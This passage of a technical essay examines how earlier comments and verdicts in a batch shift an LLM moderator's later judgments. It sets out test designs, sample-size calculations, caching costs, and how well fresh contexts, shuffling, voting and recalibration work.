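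After training, the network correctly classified almost every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. People with no feedback would instead have put too many numbers in the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network is biased towards the common category, as expected of a system that learns by minimising its errors.

Even this conclusion is uncertain. About 100 of the 999 numbers in the test set should have been above 0.5, but the published results count 161 members of the rare category. This is probably because the labels came from a probability curve, which gives a number of 0.4, for example, a 12% chance of the rare label. That curve would produce about 155 rare labels on average, and a fixed boundary at 0.5 would find about 60% of them. The network's 61% may therefore reflect random labels near the boundary, with little or no shift towards the majority.

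Whichever interpretation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about large language models. The correct label depended only on the last number, so training rewarded the network for ignoring the four before it, whereas large language models learn from text in which earlier words often change the meaning of later ones. The network also learned the task by updating its weights on correct labels, while a moderator's weights stay fixed as it processes twenty threats. Finally, the network had no information about how people rate things, but a language model's training text includes many human ratings and comparisons, and the model may have picked up human habits of judgment from them.

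The network's small size matters less than it seems, because Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with more internal units and with other sequence lengths. They acknowledge that a more complex design might behave differently, as most of the large language models did in the experiments with search results.

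## How to test a moderator for spillover

A direct test has a moderator judge the same comments after different kinds of unrelated material, with and without its earlier verdicts in view. A website can run this test on its own moderator, mostly without human labels. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Swapping the order of two summaries can't change which is better, so a grader whose preference changes with the order must be wrong at least once. Likewise, if a moderator hides the "genius" remark after twenty threats but leaves it up after twenty friendly comments from other threads, one of the two decisions is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

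### The six conditions

The table shows the conditions, with invented percentages of targets that the moderator flags in each.

| Before the target | Earlier verdicts hidden | Earlier verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | – |
| Neutral text | 31 | – |
| Twenty harmless comments | 33 | 31 |
| Twenty hostile comments | 29 | 36 |

The neutral text, such as part of an encyclopedia article, should have as many tokens as each set of comments. Where the verdicts are hidden, a fixed word such as "received" can replace each one to keep the layout the same. The verdicts shown should be the ones the moderator gave those comments in fresh contexts, because Xie and Alanwar found signs that ratings that don't match their comments have their own disruptive effect on a model. The hostile comments must not address the moderator, or the test will measure how it responds to injected instructions.

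Each comparison isolates one possible cause:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Change in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text against nothing | a longer prompt | +1 |
| Harmless comments against neutral text, no verdicts | having read other comments | +2 |
| Hostile against harmless comments, no verdicts | hostile wording | −4 |
| Verdicts shown against hidden, after harmless comments | a run of "harmless" verdicts | −2 |
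| Verdicts shown against hidden, after hostile comments | a run of "harmful" verdicts | +7 |
| Hostile comments with verdicts against nothing | everything together | +6 |

In this example, a team that compared only the hostile history with a fresh context would find a 6-point rise and might blame the abusive wording. The wording made later comments look milder, but the earlier verdicts in the history had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The harmless comments are an essential control because a history can change later verdicts without being hostile, as Temkit's balanced filler did.

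The design can't separate the effect of the word "harmful" from the effect of a hostile comment, since the word always appears beside one. Testers could add a condition that puts "harmful" beside harmless comments, but any effect might then come from the mismatch between the word and the comments.

The instruction should be identical in all conditions, including the one with no history. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) took this precaution in a small experiment on code. Graders compared two programs, sometimes with a third shown that could not win, and the prompt always told them to compare only the first two. The third program made no difference to gpt-oss-120b. With it, Qwen3.8 recognised equivalent programs less often (86% of comparisons, down from 100%) but chose a correct program over a faulty one more often (98%, up from 92%). Extra material can therefore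 help with one kind of item and hurt with another, so a test that uses only one kind could be misleading.

### Choosing the targets

The targets should include clearly harmless, borderline and clearly harmful comments, and none should share a thread, an author or a topic with the history. Clearly harmless comments reveal new false flags, and clearly harmful ones can reveal contrast. If the moderator already flags every clearly harmful comment, though, only its ratings can show that it has become harsher toward them.

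The harmful targets also guard against mistaking a moderator that never flags anything for one that resists spillover. A similar problem arises when testing graders. The main experiment by Usami and colleagues was a null test, which gave graders two identical answers and counted how often they preferred one. In the primary study, two Qwen models never did so in 102 pairs, under either a neutral or a strict instruction. But a grader that calls every pair a tie would also pass this test. When one answer was better, Qwen2.5-32B chose it 82% of the time under the neutral instruction and only 59% under the strict one, mostly because it declared more ties.

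The team can find borderline comments by having the moderator judge many candidates several times each in fresh contexts and keeping those with mixed verdicts. It then needs to make new calls for the no-history condition rather than reusing these verdicts, because comments selected partly by chance will tend to give different results when judged again.

### Repeated calls and trivial changes

A moderator can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable output. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only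 from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The amount of noise also depends on the material. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a Claude model labelled chatbot responses, some of them identical. It gave mixed labels to identical responses for 0.2% of prompts when the responses came from Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8% when they came from Qwen 2.5. A moderation team therefore has to measure the noise on its own targets. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per grader.

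Trivial changes to a prompt usually alter a grader's labels more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a grader that sorted research questions into categories. Two identical reruns agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the category names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57. A spillover test should therefore include a reworded instruction, as Xie and Alanwar's did, and renamed verdict labels.

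The random noise baseline flips verdicts, but on average equally in both directions, so it doesn't shift the flag rate. Rewording the instruction can flip verdicts and also make the moderator stricter overall. If hostile comments raise the flag rate by 3 points and replacing "harmful" with a synonym raises it by 5, the spillover may be real, but the prompt's wording matters more, and the spillover might disappear the next time someone edits the prompt.

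### The order of the calls

The order of the calls can distort the result even if every call starts with a new prompt. A provider might update the model halfway through, and if all the hostile histories came last, the update would look like spillover. One call could also conceivably affect the next through the provider's cache.

Usami and colleagues noticed that they could not rule out either possibility because their first study used a fixed schedule. They repeated it with a Williams design, a set of sequences in which each condition appears equally often in each position and immediately follows every other condition equally often. For four conditions, the sequences ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB work, and six conditions need six sequences. In their study on new items, they divided the calls into twelve time blocks, balanced the conditions within the design, and fixed the whole schedule before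 the first call.

The precaution made no difference in the repeated study, where all 816 valid verdicts were the same as before. It is still worthwhile because it has no downside, and a team that uses a commercial model can't check what the provider changed.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the moderator judges $n$ targets after harmless and after hostile comments. Let $b$ be the number it flags only after the hostile comments and $c$ the number it flags only after the harmless ones. The test then has four outcomes:

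- The mean change in harm rating is the average of each target's rating after hostile comments minus its rating after harmless ones. It can detect shifts too small to cross the threshold.
- The change in flag rate is $(b-c)/n$. It is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast.
- The flip rate is $(b+c)/n$, which ignores direction.
- The false-flag rate is the share of clearly harmless targets that the moderator flags. This is the only outcome that requires people to agree on the right answer.

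The following invented results for 1,000 targets show why the flip rate isn't enough.

| | Flagged after hostile comments | Not flagged after hostile comments |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged after harmless comments** | 325 | 75 |
| **Not flagged after harmless comments** | 75 | 525 |

The moderator changed 150 decisions, a flip rate of 15%, but flagged 400 comments in each condition. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on authorization for AI agents, summarises the balance between flips in the two directions as a "noise fraction", which is 0.5 when they cancel, as they do here. If the moderator had added 90 flags and removed 60, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the flag rate would have risen by 3 percentage points.

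### How many targets the test needs

Detecting that 3-point rise takes a surprisingly large sample. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two sets of verdicts on the same items. For flags it becomes

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the flip rate and $\delta$ is the change in flag rate. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $\psi = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.03$,

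$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.15 - 0.0009)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}300$$

If 30% of decisions changed, detecting the same 3-point rise would take about 2,600 targets, because the extra flips in both directions make a net change harder to see. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes the same point about clinical trials. The team can estimate the flip rate with a small pilot before choosing a sample size.

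All 1,300 targets must be of the kind the claim is about, so a claim about borderline comments needs 1,300 borderline comments. Running each target five times makes its verdict more reliable, but the five runs still count as one target. With six conditions and five runs, the test takes 39,000 calls, a little under half as many as Temkit's study.

It takes more if targets share histories, because their results are then correlated, like several people's labels for the same tweet. Kotawala multiplies the sample by

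$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of targets per history and $\rho$ is the correlation between their changes. With 20 targets per history and a correlation of only 0.05, the requirement almost doubles, to about 2,500. In one comparison of two models on a knowledge test, clustering by subject raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621. Drawing a new set of comments for each target avoids the problem and also keeps the result from depending on a few particular threats.

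Kotawala also warns against a common way of adjusting standard sample-size calculators, several of which assume that the two conditions use different items. Multiplying their output by one minus the correlation between the conditions can give half the number of items needed. In Kotawala's example, three of five tools led to 515 items instead of 1,028.

Usami and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that nothing changed. The team has to choose in advance the largest shift it would tolerate and show that the data exclude it. With 1,300 targets, a 15% flip rate and no observed net change, the 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 points, which excludes a 3-point shift but not a 1-point one. Similarly, a moderator that wrongly flags none of 102 harmless comments could still have an underlying false-flag rate of up to 2.9%, by the calculation that Usami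 and colleagues applied to their 102 identical pairs.

### Errors that produce a false finding

Sorted items create a trend without any spillover, as in Temkit's list. Assigning histories to targets at random prevents this.

When the comment being judged is related to the history, such as a reply to an earlier comment, the effect of relevant context looks like spillover. In Yue and Vance's study, the version of the prompt with the parent comment also said that the comment was there "for context" and told the model to rate only the reply. This added wording could have caused some of the rise in flags.

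Answers that a program can't read as a verdict are harder to notice. Suppose a moderator judges 1,000 comments without a history, flagging 300, clearing 600 and answering "it depends" on 100. If the analysis drops the unclear answers, the flag rate is 33.3%. Now suppose that adding a history leads the moderator to give verdicts on those 100 comments, flagging 60 of them. The flag rate rises by 2.7 points to 36.0%, although none of the original 900 verdicts has changed. In Temkit's data, 9.7% of answers were unreadable without a history and 6.3% after mostly rejected items.

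The gap can be far larger. Usami and colleagues tested a version of Devstral Small 2 that often wrapped its answers in formatting their program did not accept. This made 188 of 306 answers unreadable under the neutral instruction and 23 of 306 under the strict one. They counted unreadable answers as failures and drew no conclusions about a model when these exceeded 1% of its output. Forcing a fixed output format helps. Ayyagari introduced one after about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in a pilot were unreadable.

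The last error is misreading the sign of a score. This can happen with any score that, like Temkit's, counts different answers after different histories. The team can keep the sign's meaning consistent by subtracting the flag rate after harmless comments from the rate after hostile ones. It can then check its code by telling the moderator in one condition to flag anything even slightly rude. If the score for that condition isn't clearly positive, the analysis is wrong or the moderator is ignoring its instructions.

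## What fresh contexts, shuffling, voting and calibration remove

Judging each comment in a fresh context eliminates spillover between comments. Shuffling, voting and moving the threshold leave much of it in place. At current prices, voting also usually costs more than using fresh contexts. Batching still makes sense for some work, mainly where no single verdict matters much.

### One comment per prompt

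A fresh context removes the spillover whether it came from the wording of the earlier threats or from the verdicts on them, so an engineer can fix the problem without finding the cause.

Judging each comment in a fresh context doesn't remove the grader's other faults. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, rewording the instruction changed 3–5% of the five smaller models' harm decisions on single comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity even when it judged each comment alone.

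A verdict on a comment graded alone isn't a gold standard either. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the thresholds so that single-item and batched grading gave the same number of positive decisions, then compared each with the majority verdict from thirteen other batches. The single-item verdict disagreed with that majority on 10.4% of items, about as often as the verdict from one more random batch (11.0%). The advantage of grading a comment alone is that other people's comments can't affect the verdict.

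A new request isn't always a fresh context. OpenAI's and Google's interfaces let a request include the identifier of an earlier one, which brings back the earlier conversation. Software can also reinsert old material as a session summary, a stored memory, a running count of removals or an earlier score for the same comment. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, past cases retrieved from a database changed the model's decisions even though there was no earlier conversation. A reset has to clear everything that depends on other items. An engineer can check this by logging the full prompts for two comments judged an hour apart. The prompts should differ only in the comment and its own context.

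Prompt caching makes fresh contexts affordable without undoing the reset. A cache stores the model's intermediate computations for the unchanged opening of a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same instructions again. If the cached part ends before the comment, it contains no information from other comments.

An attention mask can isolate comments within a single prompt. Attention is the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one, and a mask blocks some of those connections. Xie and Alanwar recommend a mask that lets each comment and its verdict draw only on the shared instructions and that comment. If the mask only separates the comments from each other, a verdict can still draw on all of them and change depending on what else is in the batch. The label beside a comment and the position numbers of its tokens must also not depend on its place in the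 batch. Xie and Alanwar did not test such a mask. Installing one requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

### What isolation costs

Suppose the instructions have $S = 2{,}000$ tokens, each comment has $L = 100$ tokens, a batch holds $k = 25$ comments, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price ($c = 0.1$). The table gives the cost per comment in full-price input tokens, excluding output and the one-time cost of filling the cache.

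| Layout | Formula | Cost per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | $S + L$ | 2,100 |
| Running conversation of 25, cached | $c\left(S + \frac{k-1}{2}L\right) + L$ | 420 |
| Alone, cached instructions | $cS + L$ | 300 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | $S/k + L$ | 180 |
| Batch of 25, cached instructions | $cS/k + L$ | 108 |

A website that moves from running conversations to fresh contexts saves money as well as removing spillover, because the model no longer has to reread all the earlier comments at every turn. Temkit writes that fresh contexts cost more because they rule out prompt caching, but they only rule out caching the conversation history. The shared instructions can still be cached.

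In this example, isolation costs almost three times as much as cached batches. The difference is smaller on several current models, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI, Google and Google Cloud. The table shows prices and minimum lengths from late 2026.

| Model | Price of cached tokens (share of normal) | Shortest prompt it can cache (tokens) | Cost per comment, judged alone |
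|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 512 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | 512 | 200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0.05 | 1,024 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.1 | 512 | 300 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.1 | 4,096 | 2,100 (instructions too short) |

On Claude Fable 5.2, judging each comment in a fresh context is cheaper than using uncached batches of 25, as it is whenever $c$ is below $1/k$ (0.04 here). On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic suggests for classification, the input for a million comments would cost about $30 in fresh contexts, $18 in uncached batches and $11 in cached ones. For a website that runs its own model, cached instructions of any length cost almost nothing, so fresh contexts cost about as much as cached batches.

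Gemini 3.8 Flash can't cache the 2,000 tokens of instructions because they are below its 4,096-token minimum, so each comment costs the full 2,100 tokens. Adding worked examples to reach the minimum would cut the cost to the equivalent of about 510 full-price tokens, but the examples could change the verdicts and would need testing.

The position of the cached section matters too. Anthropic's automatic setting caches the prompt up to its last block, here the comment, so every request would incur the 25% surcharge for storing a new entry and never reuse one. The total charge would be 2,625 tokens per comment. Placing the cache marker at the end of the instructions avoids this. With GPT-6.2 models, developers should put the shared instructions in a message at the start, because the separate instructions field comes after the input and OpenAI bills it at full price every time.

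Small jobs gain less from caching. With only 25 comments, the surcharge on the first request raises the average cost of isolation to about 392, more than twice that of a single uncached batch. Other requests also cannot use Anthropic's cache until the first response begins, so a website that sends all its comments at once pays full price for many of them.

### Shuffling spreads spillover

Shuffling stops the same comments from always following the threats, but it doesn't remove whatever effect the threats have on the comments that do follow them. Suppose a queue of 500 comments is split into batches of 25, with one prompt per batch, and includes twenty threats from a single thread. If the threats stay together in one batch, only five other comments share a prompt with them. After shuffling, each batch contains one threat on average, and about 300 innocent comments share a prompt with at least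 one.

Shuffling helps if one threat has little influence on later judgments and twenty have a lot. If a single threat is enough to affect later judgments, shuffling exposes sixty times as many comments to the same problem. Temkit can't distinguish these cases because all its histories had at least five comments.

A website that judges each comment several times can balance the orders with a Williams design, just as testers can use one to balance their conditions. Here is one for a threat, an insult, a question and a thank-you note:

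| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat | Insult | Thanks | Question |
| 2 | Insult | Question | Threat | Thanks |
| 3 | Question | Thanks | Insult | Threat |
| 4 | Thanks | Threat | Question | Insult |

One way to build it is to number the comments 0 to 3 and start with the order 0, 1, 3, 2. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 3 becoming 0. The same method works for any even number $k$ of comments, with 0, 1, $k-1$, 2, $k-2$ and so on as the first order.

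Suppose a threat adds 2 points to the score of the next comment, and the insult would otherwise score 4. The insult directly follows the threat only in the first of the four orders, so it scores 6 once and 4 three times, for an average of 4.5. The question and the thank-you note also gain half a point on average. The design spreads the spillover equally across the three comments but doesn't remove any of it.

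Equal treatment improves ranking only slightly. Li and Ding simulated graders choosing the best of six items. With a grader modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favours the first position, a Williams design picked the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than random orders did. It gave no gain with a grader modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which treats positions more evenly. The advantage also shrinks in larger batches, because the first position is a smaller share of all positions. A complete design for 24 comments would require judging each one 24 times.

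Interleaving probably harmful comments with probably harmless ones, as Temkit recommends, prevents long runs of one verdict, but it did worse than sorting in Temkit's own comparison with fresh contexts. It also requires guessing whether each comment is harmful before the moderator judges it, perhaps with a keyword filter, and that guess can influence the result. If the two kinds strictly alternate, every suspected comment follows one that is probably harmless. A grader that tends to avoid repeating its last verdict, like those Li and Ding tested, would then be more likely to flag the suspected comments, including any that the filter picked out by mistake.

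### Voting removes less than half of the flips

A website can judge the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict on each comment. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the five smaller models on judging harm and grading student answers. They put each item in two different random batches and counted how often the two majority verdicts differed.

| Orders per batch | Flips between batches that remain | Cost per comment (cached) |
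|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 108 |
| 3 | 71–76% | 324 |
| 5 | 60–69% | 540 |
| 9 | 52–60% | 972 |

With cached instructions, even voting across three orders costs more than judging each comment alone, and it leaves almost three quarters of the flips. Voting is cheaper only if the instructions can't be cached, in which case nine batches use 1,620 tokens per comment and isolation uses 2,100.

Voting works slowly for two reasons. Reordering a batch doesn't change which comments are in it, so the average score over $m$ orders still varies between batches by

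$$V_{\text{members}} + \frac{V_{\text{order}}}{m}$$

where $V_{\text{members}}$ is the variance that comes from which comments share the batch and $V_{\text{order}}$ is the variance from their order and the comment's own position. In the voting experiment, the members contributed about 17% of the variance. With nine orders, $0.17 + 0.83/9$ leaves about 26% of it. Flips depend on the square root of the variance, so about 51% of them should remain. The measured figure for majority votes was slightly higher, at 56% on average, because a vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold.

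Even with an unlimited number of orders, Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that 4.5–8.9% of items would still get different verdicts in different batches. This share may be higher for hostile batches, because reordering twenty threats still leaves all twenty in the prompt.

Voting over batches with different members also averages out some of the effect of the other items in a batch. Xie and Alanwar put every item into fifteen random batches, and the majority verdict still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4–17.8% of items, depending on the model and task. With a single batch, the verdicts differed for 10.9–19.8% of items, so using fifteen batches instead of one removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.

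Voting returns whichever verdict is most common across batches. Suppose a moderator flags a comment shown alone but flags it in only 30% of random batches. A single batch will clear the comment 70% of the time, and a majority vote over fifteen batches will clear it 95% of the time. Here voting makes the verdict more consistent, but also more likely to differ from the one the comment gets alone.

Averaging worked no better for comments near the threshold. In their earlier study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar averaged results over six batches in which the neighbouring comments were chosen to be harmless or harmful. For four of the six models, 10–24% of decisions on comments near the threshold still differed from the decisions made when each comment was judged alone.

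### Moving the threshold or changing the prompt

If a hostile batch adds exactly one point to every score, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 restores every decision, but few shifts are that uniform. Suppose the "genius" remark rises from 4 to 6 and a nastier comment rises from 5 to 6. Their scores are now equal, so no threshold can hide the nastier comment and leave the remark up. If the nastier comment instead falls to 3, the website hides the "genius" remark and leaves the nastier comment up. The flag rate hasn't changed, so recalibrating to match the old rate would do nothing.

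Xie and Alanwar recalibrated the batched verdicts in this way. The majority verdict across fifteen batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 10.4% of items on average, down from 12.6%. Recalibration removed about half of the disagreement on harm for the small Gemma-4 and Granite, which had become much more lenient in batches, and less for the other models. In the Chinese study, it made almost no difference to the share of changed decisions, which went from 6.5% to 6.6% on one test set and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other.

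A single threshold also can't correct for spillover that varies with each batch's content. If hostile batches make a moderator harsher and friendly ones make it more lenient, the average shift may be zero, and the recalibrated threshold will be wrong for both kinds of batch.

Changing the prompt is easier but unreliable. Models still flipped often when told that each student answer is graded on its own. Chen and colleagues tried personality prompts on relevance scoring, and the effects varied by query. A highly neurotic personality narrowed the gap in GPT-3.5's scores between strong and weak openings in seven of eight setups for exploratory searches, but in only two of eight for known-item searches. An unconscientious personality narrowed it in all eight setups for Llama 3 70B and seven for Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues didn't check accuracy, and a grader told to be careless may simply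 be worse at scoring.

### Routing borderline comments and monitoring the rest

Temkit suggests reserving fresh contexts for comments on which the moderator is uncertain, since these verdicts change most. This would help, but confident verdicts change too. Suppose the moderator is uncertain about 20% of comments, and a new batch flips its verdicts on 30% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 14% of all verdicts flip, including 8 points from the confident ones, so using fresh contexts only for uncertain comments would leave more than half of the flips. The benefit also depends on the model. Among the five smaller models that Xie and Alanwar tested, the share of uncertain items on harm and student answers ranged from 2.4% to 47.8%.

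Finding the uncertain comments is harder. The most reliable way is to judge each one alone, but that already gives every comment a fresh context. Confidence within a batch can be misleading, as with the biology answer that Qwen3-4B misgraded with complete certainty. A cheaper model could select the comments to route, though it may be uncertain about different comments than the main model is.

For pipelines that keep batching, Temkit recommends watching the running share of accepted and rejected items. A sudden change can reveal a broken moderator, but it isn't good evidence of spillover, because the flag rate should also rise when more people post threats, and it stays the same when flips in the two directions cancel out. Even if the mix of comments stayed constant, it would take about 1,900 comments to detect a rise in the flag rate from 30% to 33% with 80% probability.

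Judging a random sample of the same comments again in fresh contexts avoids the first two problems. It compares each comment with itself, so a change in the mix of comments can't distort the result, and it counts flips in both directions. The input for 1,300 comments, the sample size calculated earlier for a 3-point shift, would cost about four cents on Claude Haiku 5.5.

### What works for human moderators

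People can't start over with a fresh context, so the closest substitute is a second opinion from someone who has been working through a different queue and hasn't just read the same threats.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each person a separate random order. Like a Williams design, this would spread the influence of particular neighbouring items over many others, but it would not remove a change that affects everyone late in a shift.

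There is little evidence for breaks. Rest should help a tired moderator, but no experiment described here tests whether it restores the moderator's earlier standard. One annotator of research papers even applied a different standard after a night's rest. Rewarding accuracy has better support, since it almost stopped the loan officers in India from avoiding streaks.

### The case for batching

Batching has worked well in research that codes large collections of text. Pipal and colleagues estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four variables with a mid-priced model costs about $337 with one tweet and one variable per prompt, but under $50 with 25 tweets and all four variables per prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 percentage points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. In the range they recommend, the loss was smaller than the disagreement between the human coders.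 The choice of model also affected accuracy more than batch size did.

Batching may sometimes improve accuracy. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), a study of prompts for classifying social science texts, reports that one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice in over half of the configurations tested with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study compared five batch sizes. If size made no difference, one text per prompt would still fail to come first about 80% of the time.

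Caching now provides much of the saving that once required batching. In the worked example, it cuts the cost of judging a comment alone by 86%, from 2,100 to 300. But caching can't always be used. Claude Haiku 4.5 can't cache fewer than 4,096 tokens, and the four-variable instructions that Pipal and colleagues used had only about 2,300, so batching was the practical way to save money.

Large batches can reduce accuracy or leave items without usable answers. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found that three Qwen3 models kept their accuracy in batches of fewer than 16 news items or fewer than 8 mathematics problems, but it fell sharply as batches grew towards 64. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), going from 10 to 50 items per batch halved the cost and left the accuracy measure at 82–83%, but the share of items without any prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. *Open-Weight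 LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that batching made local models 1.23 to 1.86 times as fast, but even with only ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items in one task.

Batching is easiest to justify when the verdicts are clear-cut or when only the total matters. New batches changed just 3–4% of decisions on star ratings. A researcher estimating how much of a forum is abusive can tolerate errors that cancel out, after checking that they don't lean in one direction, but a wrong verdict on the "genius" remark still affects the person who wrote it, even if an error in someone else's favour balances the total.

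A website can also save money by asking several questions about one comment in the same prompt, such as whether it is a threat, an insult or spam. The site then pays for the instructions once instead of once per question, and the prompt contains no one else's comments. Pipal and colleagues found that asking up to ten questions at once lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for seven of their eight models, although they tested this only with tweets in batches, not one at a time. The answers about a comment may still influence one another.
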